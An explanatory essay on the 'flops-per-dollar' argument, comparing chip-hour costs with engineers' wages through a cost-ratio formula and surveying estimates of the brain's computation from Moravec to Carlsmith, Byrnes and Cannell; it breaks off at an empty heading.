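# Comparing the cost of computation with the cost of human engineering labour

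## The argument in its simplest form

The flops-per-dollar argument compares the price of computation with the price of skilled human thought. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have made versions of it since at least the 1990s. They estimate how much computation a machine would need to do one person's mental work, then compare the hourly cost of that computation with what an employer pays for an hour of the person's time. If the machine is cheaper, they conclude that machine labour will undercut human labour once suitable software exists. If it is more expensive, they ask how far the price of computation still has to fall. The human in the comparison is usually an engineer or programmer, whose time is expensive and who already works largely on a computer.

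The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The programs behind current AI systems consist almost entirely of these operations, so counting them gives a fair first measure of how much hardware a program needs. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Many authors write "FLOPS" for both, which causes confusion because FLOP measures an amount, like litres, while FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

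AI companies rent much of their hardware by the chip-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip. The rent covers the chip, the electricity, the building and the provider's profit. If a company buys the hardware outright, the purchase price must be converted to an hourly cost before it can be compared with wages, usually by dividing it by the hours in the machine's working life. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, for instance, assumes five years' continuous use, or about 43,800 hours, so a purchase price of $3 × 10^-9 for each FLOP/s of speed becomes about $7 × 10^-14 per hour.

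An hour of engineering costs an employer more than the salary for that hour, so the figure that matters is the fully loaded cost, which adds taxes, benefits, equipment and management to the yearly salary.

### Why forecasters compare the two prices

Katja Grace (2015), of the forecasting research group AI Impacts, stated the argument most simply. Hardware had been getting cheaper for about seventy-five years, and if the brain is something like a computer, it is natural to ask what happens when a large project can afford as much computation as a brain performs. The brain might run on algorithmic ideas so easy that somebody with enough hardware would soon find them, or on methods so clever that no amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. Grace thought the truth probably lay between these two, and that human-level AI was therefore disproportionately likely to appear when brain-sized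 hardware becomes affordable.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he suggested about $1,000 for the "brain". He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to imitate a human mind, but he did not expect anyone to use them for that. They cost tens of millions of dollars, humans were plentiful and inexpensive by comparison, and physicists needed the machines for calculations that nothing else could do.

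The principle is sound, but $1,000 is a strange threshold. Grace pointed out that a $1,000 brain that runs for a few years, at only forty hours a week, costs 16 cents an hour, while its owner could earn several hundred times as much from its work. She expected someone to build such a machine by the time it cost about $1 million, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a person at $50 an hour should be worth roughly that. The two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, a gap that Grace estimated falling prices would take a bit over a decade to close. The disagreement is only about when replacing a person becomes worthwhile. Break-even is the natural answer, and later versions mostly adopt it. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), for example, multiplies $100 an hour for a human by the hours in three years to get $2.6 million, the most that an equivalent machine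 could cost and still compete.

Grace's first calculation used Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, which converts to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One FLOP/s of speed cost around $10^-13 per hour in 2015, so a brain's worth of computation cost $3 an hour, compared with $100 for the person. She remarked that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun, and the two costs would have crossed in about 2009. Larger estimates of the brain's computation gave her prices of up to a trillion dollars an hour.

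### The 2002 calculation

The most instructive early version of the argument is *Hardware Progress* (2002), an email that Dani Eder sent on 27 March to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Eugene Leitl forwarded it the same day to a list for people who build Beowulf clusters, which are supercomputers made of ordinary PCs. In a few lines, Eder went from a shopping list to a forecast, and nearly every step has a counterpart in the versions that people still put forward.

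Eder started with the price of one node of such a cluster, using component prices from a comparison website:

| Component | Price |
|---|---|
| Case and power supply | $30 |
| Motherboard | $58 |
| Processor (AMD Duron, 1.3 GHz) | $81 |
| Memory (1.5 GB) | $227 |
| Hard disks (160 GB) | $214 |
| Networking | $100 |
| Total | $710 |

Eder estimated that the processor performed 1.375 floating-point operations per clock cycle when a program used it efficiently. At 1.3 billion cycles a second, that is about 1.79 billion FLOP/s. Dividing the $710 total by 1.79 gives $397 for each billion FLOP/s. (The division in the message mistakenly shows $722, but the $397 comes from the correct total.) The same calculation had given $600 four months earlier and $437 two months earlier.

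Eder used an estimate of 100 TFLOP/s, or 10^14 FLOP/s, for the computing power of a human mind, which the message calls optimistic. This is numerically equal to Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). At $397 per billion FLOP/s, that much computing power would have cost $39.7 million and required about 56,000 of the nodes in the table.

Then came the human side. A technical professional cost $120,000 a year in total. The hardware had five years to pay for itself. And a computer, which does not sleep or go home, could put in five times as many productive hours as an average person. So the most that a machine equivalent to one person could cost, and still be worth buying, was

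$120,000 × 5 years × 5 = $3 million.

Eder called this the economic crossover. In March 2002 the hardware cost 13 times too much. Closing that gap would take 3.7 doublings of performance per dollar (Eder wrote "about 3.5"), which Eder expected within four years. AMD planned to make chips with 65-nanometre features by 2006, and Eder thought this should cut costs twentyfold, bringing the price of enough hardware for a mind down to about $2 million.

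Two readers of the Beowulf list disputed the hardware figures within hours. Christoph Wasshuber (2002) expected costs to fall by a factor of two to five at most by 2006, and the Duke University physicist Robert G. Brown (2002) doubted that real programs would get near the processors' theoretical speed. Both objections concern the argument's inputs, not its form. If the price per FLOP/s is wrong, correcting it moves the crossover by a few years. The email's argument is well structured because each input is a separate number that a critic can dispute on its own.

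### The formula and a baseline

Eder compared purchase prices. Hourly prices are more convenient now that companies rent their chips, and they make the symmetry between computation and labour easier to see.

Take the person first. An employer pays W dollars a year for T hours, and a share e of those hours goes into the work itself, the rest into meetings, email, training and so on. One productive human hour therefore costs

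H = W / (T × e).

Now the machine. To do one person's mental work at that person's pace it needs F FLOP/s, the human-equivalent computation. A chip has a peak speed of P FLOP/s, but real programs reach only a share u of it, the utilisation, so each chip delivers P × u. Dividing F by that gives the number of chips that make up one worker. Each of them costs p dollars per hour, so an equivalent machine hour costs

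M = p × F / (P × u).

The cost ratio is the first price over the second:

R = H / M.

When R is above 1, the machine is cheaper, and when R is 10, a dollar buys ten times as much machine work as human work. Because the formula contains only multiplication and division, an error in any input throws R off by the same factor. If F is ten times too low, R is ten times too high. Doubling salaries or halving chip rents doubles R. A smaller productive share also raises R, because the less of the working day a person spends on the actual work, the more expensive each productive hour is.

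A simple set of round numbers gives a baseline.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Fully loaded cost of the employee | $250,000 a year |
| T | Paid hours | 2,000 a year |
| e | Productive share of paid hours | 1 |
| p | Price of a chip-hour | $2 |
| P | Peak speed of the chip | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| F | Human-equivalent computation | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| u | Utilisation | 1 |

The chip is Nvidia's H100, whose peak is about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a fairly coarse precision that AI programs commonly use. If F equals P and the chip is fully utilised, one chip is equivalent to one worker. An hour of human work costs $250,000 / 2,000 = $125 and an hour of machine work costs $2, so R = 125 / 2 = 62.5.

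Some of these values favour one side or the other, since nobody works productively for every paid hour and no real program keeps a chip at its peak. Setting e and u to 1 leaves both corrections out at first, so that the effect of each is clear when it is added. The salary figure is in line with current practice. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, used the same $250,000 in a 2026 blog post as the yearly market value of a software engineer.

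The argument takes its name from another way of stating the same result. In an hour the chip performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP for $2, which is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If a person's thinking amounts to 10^15 FLOP/s, an hour of it is also 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, but it costs the employer $125, which is only 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. The ratio of the chip's figure to the person's is again 62.5. This form is useful because it separates the chip's FLOP per dollar, which anyone can read off a price list, from the person's, which depends on a disputed estimate.

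The figures in Eder's email can be put in the same form. If the 2002 cluster never stops, it runs for 43,800 hours over five years, and $39.7 million spread over those hours is $906 an hour. If that is five times the productive hours of a person, a person works 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 productive hours a year, which at $120,000 a year cost about $68 each. R is then 0.076, or about one thirteenth, which is the reciprocal of Eder's gap of 13.

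The rise from 0.076 to 62.5, a factor of about 830, comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware. Computation at the baseline price is about 4,500 times cheaper than in Eder's parts list, while an hour of human labour costs 1.8 times as much. The baseline also allows ten times as much computation for a mind as Eder did, which makes the rise ten times smaller than it would otherwise be. The computing prices are not exactly comparable, because Eder left out electricity, buildings and staff, which a rental price includes, and the H100's 16-bit operations are cruder than what counted as floating-point operations on a 2002 processor. But no plausible correction for these differences would cancel a factor in the thousands.

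The $2 rent is now a low figure. H100 rental prices have risen, though one might have expected an ageing chip to get steadily cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year rental contracts rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported another weekly gain for the H100. The baseline keeps $2 because it is a round number and easy to correct. At $2.74 the cost ratio falls from 62.5 to 46, and at $3.53 it falls to 35.

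### What has to be true for the ratio to matter

R = 62.5 means that an hour of an engineer's time costs 62.5 times as much as an hour of chip time. This doesn't show that machines can do engineering for one sixty-second of the price, because many other things must be true before an hour of chip time can replace an hour of an engineer's work.

Anyone who uses the formula assumes that equal amounts of computation do equal amounts of work, which is plainly false for most tasks. Moravec rated the brain at 100 million MIPS but put a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, fourteen orders of magnitude less. Brown made the same point by jokingly inviting anyone with some dice and a slide rule to take over his physics simulations. The ratio is different again for chess. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997,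 had about a thirtieth of the brain's total power, and supposed that Kasparov could apply only about that fraction of his brain to the game.

One reply is that F stands for the computation a machine needs to do one person's job at that person's pace. For engineering, F is then whatever engineering requires, and the exchange rates for chess and long division are irrelevant. This is fair, but it makes F depend on the program that does the job. Nobody can measure F before that program exists, so forecasters use the brain as a guide, which brings the assumption back in. The answer depends heavily on their guess. With Eder's 10^14 FLOP/s in the baseline, the machine hour costs 20 cents and R is 625. In *A Person of Compute*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, set one person at 20 PFLOP/s, or 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. With that figure, the machine hour costs $40 and R is about 3.

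Brown's main complaint in 2002 was that the program also has to exist. "Well gee, time to start working on the software," he replied to the four-year forecast. He thought that intelligence was a problem of algorithms, that solving it could take far longer than four years, and that existing computers might already be fast enough if people knew what to run on them. If existing computers were fast enough, hardware prices could not show whether the date would come sooner or later. AI Impacts similarly allowed that software that uses hardware better than the brain does could make up for too little hardware, and that extra hardware could make up for inefficient software. It concluded that the implications of human-level hardware alone are "not straightforward". Around 2009, the hardware cost less than the $3 million threshold, but there was no artificial engineer to run on it. Foresight Institute's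 *Early retirement* put graphics processors at about $2,500 for each trillion operations per second, so a machine of the size Eder wanted cost $250,000, a twelfth of the threshold.

Software costs money to make, too, and M leaves that out. It is a running cost, the cost of using a finished model, whereas the training cost is what the developer spends once to produce it. Moravec saw in 1998 why the omission might be harmless. People learn one at a time, but a trained program can be copied, so that each customer's copy is "born" fully educated. How harmless depends on how many hours the copies work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion to train. If its copies work 10 billion hours in total, training adds 10 cents to each hour and R hardly changes. If they work only 100 million hours, it adds $10, the machine hour costs $12 rather than $2, and R drops to about 10.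 The formula suits a mass product much better than a specialised one. (The human side has an omission of its own, since W does not include the cost of twenty years of education, though the employer does not normally pay that bill.)

The formula treats every machine hour as worth the same as a productive human hour, and this assumption has a large effect on the ratio. Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a true human-level software engineer could run on an H100 or its equivalent, and estimated that the chip should then rent for over $250,000 a year, or 15 times the spot price. The baseline uses the same salary, nearly the same rent and the same one chip per worker, but its ratio is 62.5. Patel set a whole year of the chip against one salary, while the baseline gives full credit for all 8,760 hours in the year. Since a year of employment contains 2,000 hours, a chip that runs all year replaces 4.4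 engineers in the baseline. Which ratio to use depends on how the extra hours are used rather than on the chip itself. The lower ratio is safer if they go to waste, for example because the machine has to wait for a human colleague to wake up and answer a question. The higher ratio is right if there is always another useful task in the queue.

A related assumption is that the output of workers adds up. At the baseline prices, one engineer's yearly cost buys 125,000 machine hours, the number that 62.5 engineers work in a year. Treating this as 62.5 engineers for the price of one may be about right for many small, separate jobs. But in a single large design, where each decision depends on the one before, 62.5 workers may produce much less in a year than one worker would in 62.5 years, and there is no guarantee that they finish the project 62.5 times sooner. The same problem can arise within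 a single worker. Where F is larger than one chip can supply, the formula multiplies the number of chips, as Eder multiplied PCs, and assumes that 56,000 of them wired together work as fast as one machine with 56,000 times the speed.

The argument also assumes that prices stay fixed. H and M are prices from a world in which chips do not yet replace engineers one for one, and a working substitute would change both. If an H100 could do $125 of engineering in an hour, an owner who knew this would have no reason to keep renting it out at $2. Patel's post was about this effect, and it presented the $250,000 more as a forecast of where chip rents would go, for as long as factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, than as a measure of how cheap machine labour would be. Wages could change too, although he doubted that even ten million additional software engineers would greatly reduce the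 value of one. On that view, the ratio of 62.5 is the advantage available to the first employer who finds the software, while everyone else is still paying the old rent.

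## How much computation a human brain performs

The human-equivalent computation, F, is the least certain input in the baseline. With a chip-hour at $2 and an engineer's hour at $125, the machine is cheaper if F is below 6.25 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and published estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Nearly all the estimates start from the human brain, which for most of the argument's history was the only thing known to be able to do an engineer's job.

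Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough review of these estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than thirty experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. The minimum may be lower, because studying how the brain computes doesn't show how much computation a more efficient design would save.

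### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS comes from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its function unusually well, and robot-vision programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one of these. The retina processes about ten images a second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes

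10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second.

The factor of 100,000 is the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and using a different ratio would change the estimate. By Moravec's count, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower the total to 10^12. In a later retrospective, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that he had once scaled by neuron count and got 10^13.

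The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's shorter account of his work, notes that it can anticipate motion, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. From neural networks trained to predict the firing of retinal cells, Carlsmith derived 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, close to Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Multiplying by 10^3 to 10^6 to scale from the retina to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He gave these figures little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires and the retina is more specialised than the rest of the brain.

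Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. If fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and people use 1% of their visual cortex for this task, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, then the brain comes to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. He called his values for these two assumptions "very made-up", and by varying them he got estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

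### Counting signals across synapses

Most authors count the brain's signals instead. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons, connecting to them at junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron sends a spike too.

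Carlsmith's count has three steps:

- 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each make 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- If the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- At 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP per arrival is enough to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 leaves room for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar had earlier allowed 40 FLOP for this. A program must also work out whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

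His firing rates are lower than those of many earlier authors, who assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings may overstate the average, because experimenters tend to pick up the most active cells. If the true average is nearer 10, the top of the range rises to 10^18 FLOP/s.

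The brain also signals in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse between cells and electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons. Carlsmith doubted that these would add much to the total, since each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than spikes. He was less sure about learning, though he thought it would probably fit within the same range. Some evidence supports much higher numbers. David Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron, and a brain made of such networks might need 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

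These estimates rest on a limited understanding of how brains work. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated microprocessor whose every state they could observe. They found interesting patterns, but no useful description of how the chip processes information.

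### Simulating the brain in more or less detail

The computation needed to simulate a brain depends enormously on the level of detail, which can range from tracking individual molecules to leaving out individual neurons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an estimate for each level. Each estimate is the number of things the simulation tracks, multiplied by the FLOP needed to update each one and the number of updates per second.

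| Level of detail | Things tracked | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Chemistry of metabolism | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

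Sandberg and Bostrom's row for spiking neurons gives 10^18 but should come to 10^19, as Carlsmith also noticed. Even 10^18 is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, although both calculations are about spikes and synapses. Much of the difference arises because Sandberg and Bostrom count computation at every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives, which at his firing rates happens once every one to ten seconds.

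In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants expected that emulating a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism, which corresponds to between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith warned that the people at such a workshop are a heavily selected group. The participants were also considering what it takes to copy a brain, which may be much more computation than it takes to do a brain's work.

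### The energy limit

Another kind of estimate uses the brain's power consumption and the physical limits of computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Conventional computers erase bits whenever they perform a FLOP, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or about 10^19 if its multiplication circuits were like those in current chips.

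This limit would be a firm ceiling on F if the brain worked in FLOP, but the brain does not necessarily work that way. In theory, a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thought it unlikely that F exceeds the limit, partly because several experts he consulted were confident that F is far below it.

Researchers separately dispute whether the brain operates near the limit. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, points out that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to move a signal, which involves no irreversible computation. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, puts the brain within about an order of magnitude of the practical limits for its size, counting the energy needed to send signals reliably as unavoidable. Even if he is right, F could be far below 10^21. He estimates that an 8-bit multiplication in an analogue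 device like a synapse takes about 100,000 charge carriers, so the brain has enough energy for far fewer operations than bits.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and later estimates

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He relied mainly on the synapse count, which gives a range whose midpoint, in orders of magnitude, is 10^15. He took the visual-cortex estimates as a sign that this range is not much too low, and based the 10^21 figure on the energy limit. He also mentioned, but did not check, an AI Impacts (2015) estimate of about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, based on communication within the brain. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

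More recent work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a convenient unit, cites published estimates from 10^15 to 10^17, and says the question "has no canonical answer".

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The lower end assumes that each of 86 billion neurons needs 1,000 FLOP, 1,000 times a second. A neuron could not fire faster than this, because it needs a pause after each spike. Using Carlsmith's average firing rates instead gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The paper is therefore weak evidence for a higher F, unless the computer has to recalculate every neuron at the maximum rate.

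### What the spread does to the price

One FLOP/s costs $2 × 10^-15 per hour at the baseline price, a fiftieth of the 2015 rate in Grace's *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. The table shows the hourly cost of the estimates above at both rates, and the cost ratio R for an engineer at $125 an hour. The estimate of 10^16 is from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Carlsmith published his figures in 2020, but the table also prices them at Grace's 2015 rate.

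| Source of F | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Price per hour at the baseline | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as converted by Grace | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | $0.06 | 2,100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $100 | $2 | 62.5 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | $20 | 6.25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | $2,000 | 0.06 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | $100 million | $2 million | 0.00006 |
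| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity | 10^22 | $1 billion | $20 million | 0.000006 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | $1 trillion | $20 billion | 0.000000006 |

A fifty-fold fall in price is small compared with the range of estimates in the table, which spans more than eleven orders of magnitude. In 2015 the machine cost the same as a person at $100 an hour if F was 10^15, and at the baseline it breaks even at 6.25 × 10^16. Cheaper hardware has therefore changed the answer only for people who think F lies between those two values. By Moravec's estimate, the hardware was already cheap enough in 2015, but if a machine engineer must simulate the brain's metabolism, computation still has to become more than a hundred million times cheaper.

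Carlsmith's central estimate is the same as the baseline value of F, but at 10^17, the top of the range he found plausible, the machine costs $200 an hour and the human is cheaper.

### Is the brain's computation an upper bound?

If the brain does a job with a certain amount of computation, a well-designed program should not need more. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, used this reasoning to argue for a low F. He assumed 10^14 synapses rather than 10^15, and one FLOP per arriving spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

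He then argued that much of this is unnecessary, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns would have no reason to copy its neurons. A laptop takes orders of magnitude longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. In 2025 Byrnes added a real example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make his emulator run at full speed on a 3 GHz computer, a thousand times faster, while less faithful emulators had run the same games well enough on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s.

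Byrnes suggested that the saving for the brain might be a factor of 100, but said he was not justifying the number. He gave 10^14 FLOP/s as a "very conservative upper bound". He also gave a 75% probability that a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed about three years after researchers learned how to make one. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At the baseline price, that much computation costs 17 cents an hour, and R is about 750.

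In the comments below the post, Cannell accepted the figure of 10^14 spike arrivals a second but objected that a graphics chip cannot process them at anywhere near its advertised speed. Such chips reach their peak only when they multiply large, completely filled grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a few thousand of the billions of others, so a programmer has to fill the gaps in the grid with zeros, and the chip spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Cannell estimated that this turns 10^14 synapses into at least 10^15 entries, which the chip must update 100 times a second, requiring 10^17 FLOP/s. His estimate of the computation a chip needs to do the brain's work is a thousand times Byrnes's, although they agree closely about what the brain does.

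Memory requirements further complicate the comparison. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that one graphics chip from 2021 could perform a brain's operations but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store its connections. Holding one brain would take about 1,000 chips, which could run about 1,000 copies of it at once. The cost per worker depends on how many of those copies have work. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 chips cost $2,000 an hour. With a thousand jobs waiting, each worker costs $2 an hour and R is still 62.5. With only one job, the single worker costs $2,000 an hour and R is 0.06.

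The largest brain simulations support Cannell's point about hardware. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' peak speed, even though its designers had worked hard to make it efficient. Utilisation was low because most neurons are silent at any moment, and the spikes that do occur have to reach targets scattered across the machine. The average message was 357 bytes long, while the network works best with packets of several thousand bytes. At the baseline price, 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s costs $49 an hour on fully utilised chips and about $4,400 an hour at 1.1% utilisation, which gives an idea of the penalty. The sustained speed is not an estimate of F, which would also depend on how fast the simulated brain ran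 compared with a real one.

Byrnes replied that a program needs to store only what the person knows, not the brain's connections, and he thought this knowledge would fit into about 10 gigabytes. He later raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Cannell answered that compact storage has a drawback, because a compressed model has to use all of its numbers for every answer, while a large, sparse one can leave most of them unused.

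Byrnes and Cannell tried to settle the point by comparing the brain with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Byrnes estimated that a tenth of the cortex, thinking for 0.3 seconds, performs 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3 needs for a roughly comparable step. Cannell's figures gave about the same amount of computation for both, though he noted that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text. GPT-3 does not use a thousand times more computation than the brain in either calculation, even though it runs on the kind of chip that is so bad at simulating neurons. This supports Byrnes's view, at least for tasks like those language models do.

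Cannell's objection applies most strongly to estimates that divide the brain's operation count by a chip's peak speed, as the formula does when u is 1. A forecaster can correct for this by raising F or by lowering u. F = 10^17 at full utilisation gives the same price as F = 10^14 at 0.1% utilisation, but making both changes counts the same problem twice.

### Simulating a brain and doing an engineer's job

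Brain emulation, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define it, aims at a model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. An employer who needs a bridge designed or a program debugged doesn't need that match. Emulation estimates such as 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s are therefore poor values for F, unless nothing less detailed can do the work. Moravec (1998) meant his figure for efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. It works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

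An engineer's brain also controls balance, movement and smell, which most engineering software can do without. Byrnes guessed that leaving out such functions would reduce the computation needed by only a factor of about two. The reduction could be much larger if the brain is badly suited to engineering. Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, who observed in 2018 that a computer can play chess much better than any human with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes found this plausible after a rough check, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought the human brain is better suited to science than to chess, but that nobody knows by how much. He thought it conceivable that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's, but designed for science and engineering, would easily outcompete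 people at both.

F could also be larger than any estimate based on the brain. The brain's computation may well be an upper bound for the best possible program, but it doesn't limit what the first successful program will use. Carlsmith distinguishes the computation that some possible program would need from the computation needed by a program that people could actually find and train. An employer can only buy the second kind. Byrnes's greatest doubt about his estimate was that researchers might miss an important principle of the brain's design and compensate by using more computation. In early 2023, the 108 people who had answered a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. At the baseline price, that much computation costs $600 an hour, which makes R 0.2.

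## Measuring a worker in tokens instead of brain operations

Language models now do part of an engineer's job, so forecasters can estimate F without knowing how the brain works. They count the words a person reads, thinks and writes in a working day, then calculate how much computation an existing model needs to process the same amount of text. They measure the text in tokens, the pieces that a language model reads or writes at each step. A token is about three-quarters of an English word.

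A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token, it multiplies every parameter it uses by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, per parameter. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count. If a model has N active parameters and one person's work amounts to r tokens per second, then

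F = 2 × N × r.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the text before it, which adds noticeably to the total when that text is very long.

### From a working day to a chip-hour

The research organisation Epoch AI puts the speed of human thought at about 380 words a minute. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 507 tokens a minute, or about 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, a round number within the range of 50 to 300 billion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5. The calculation then has four steps:

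- One token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 FLOP.
- An hour of human thought is about 30,400 tokens, which take 6.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Spread over 3,600 seconds, this gives F = 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s.
- An H100 at peak speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the work takes 0.0017 chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it costs a third of a cent.

R is then about 37,000, because F is 600 times lower than the baseline's 10^15 FLOP/s. Like the baseline, the calculation sets utilisation to 1. It also unrealistically assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought.

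### OpenAI's digital workers

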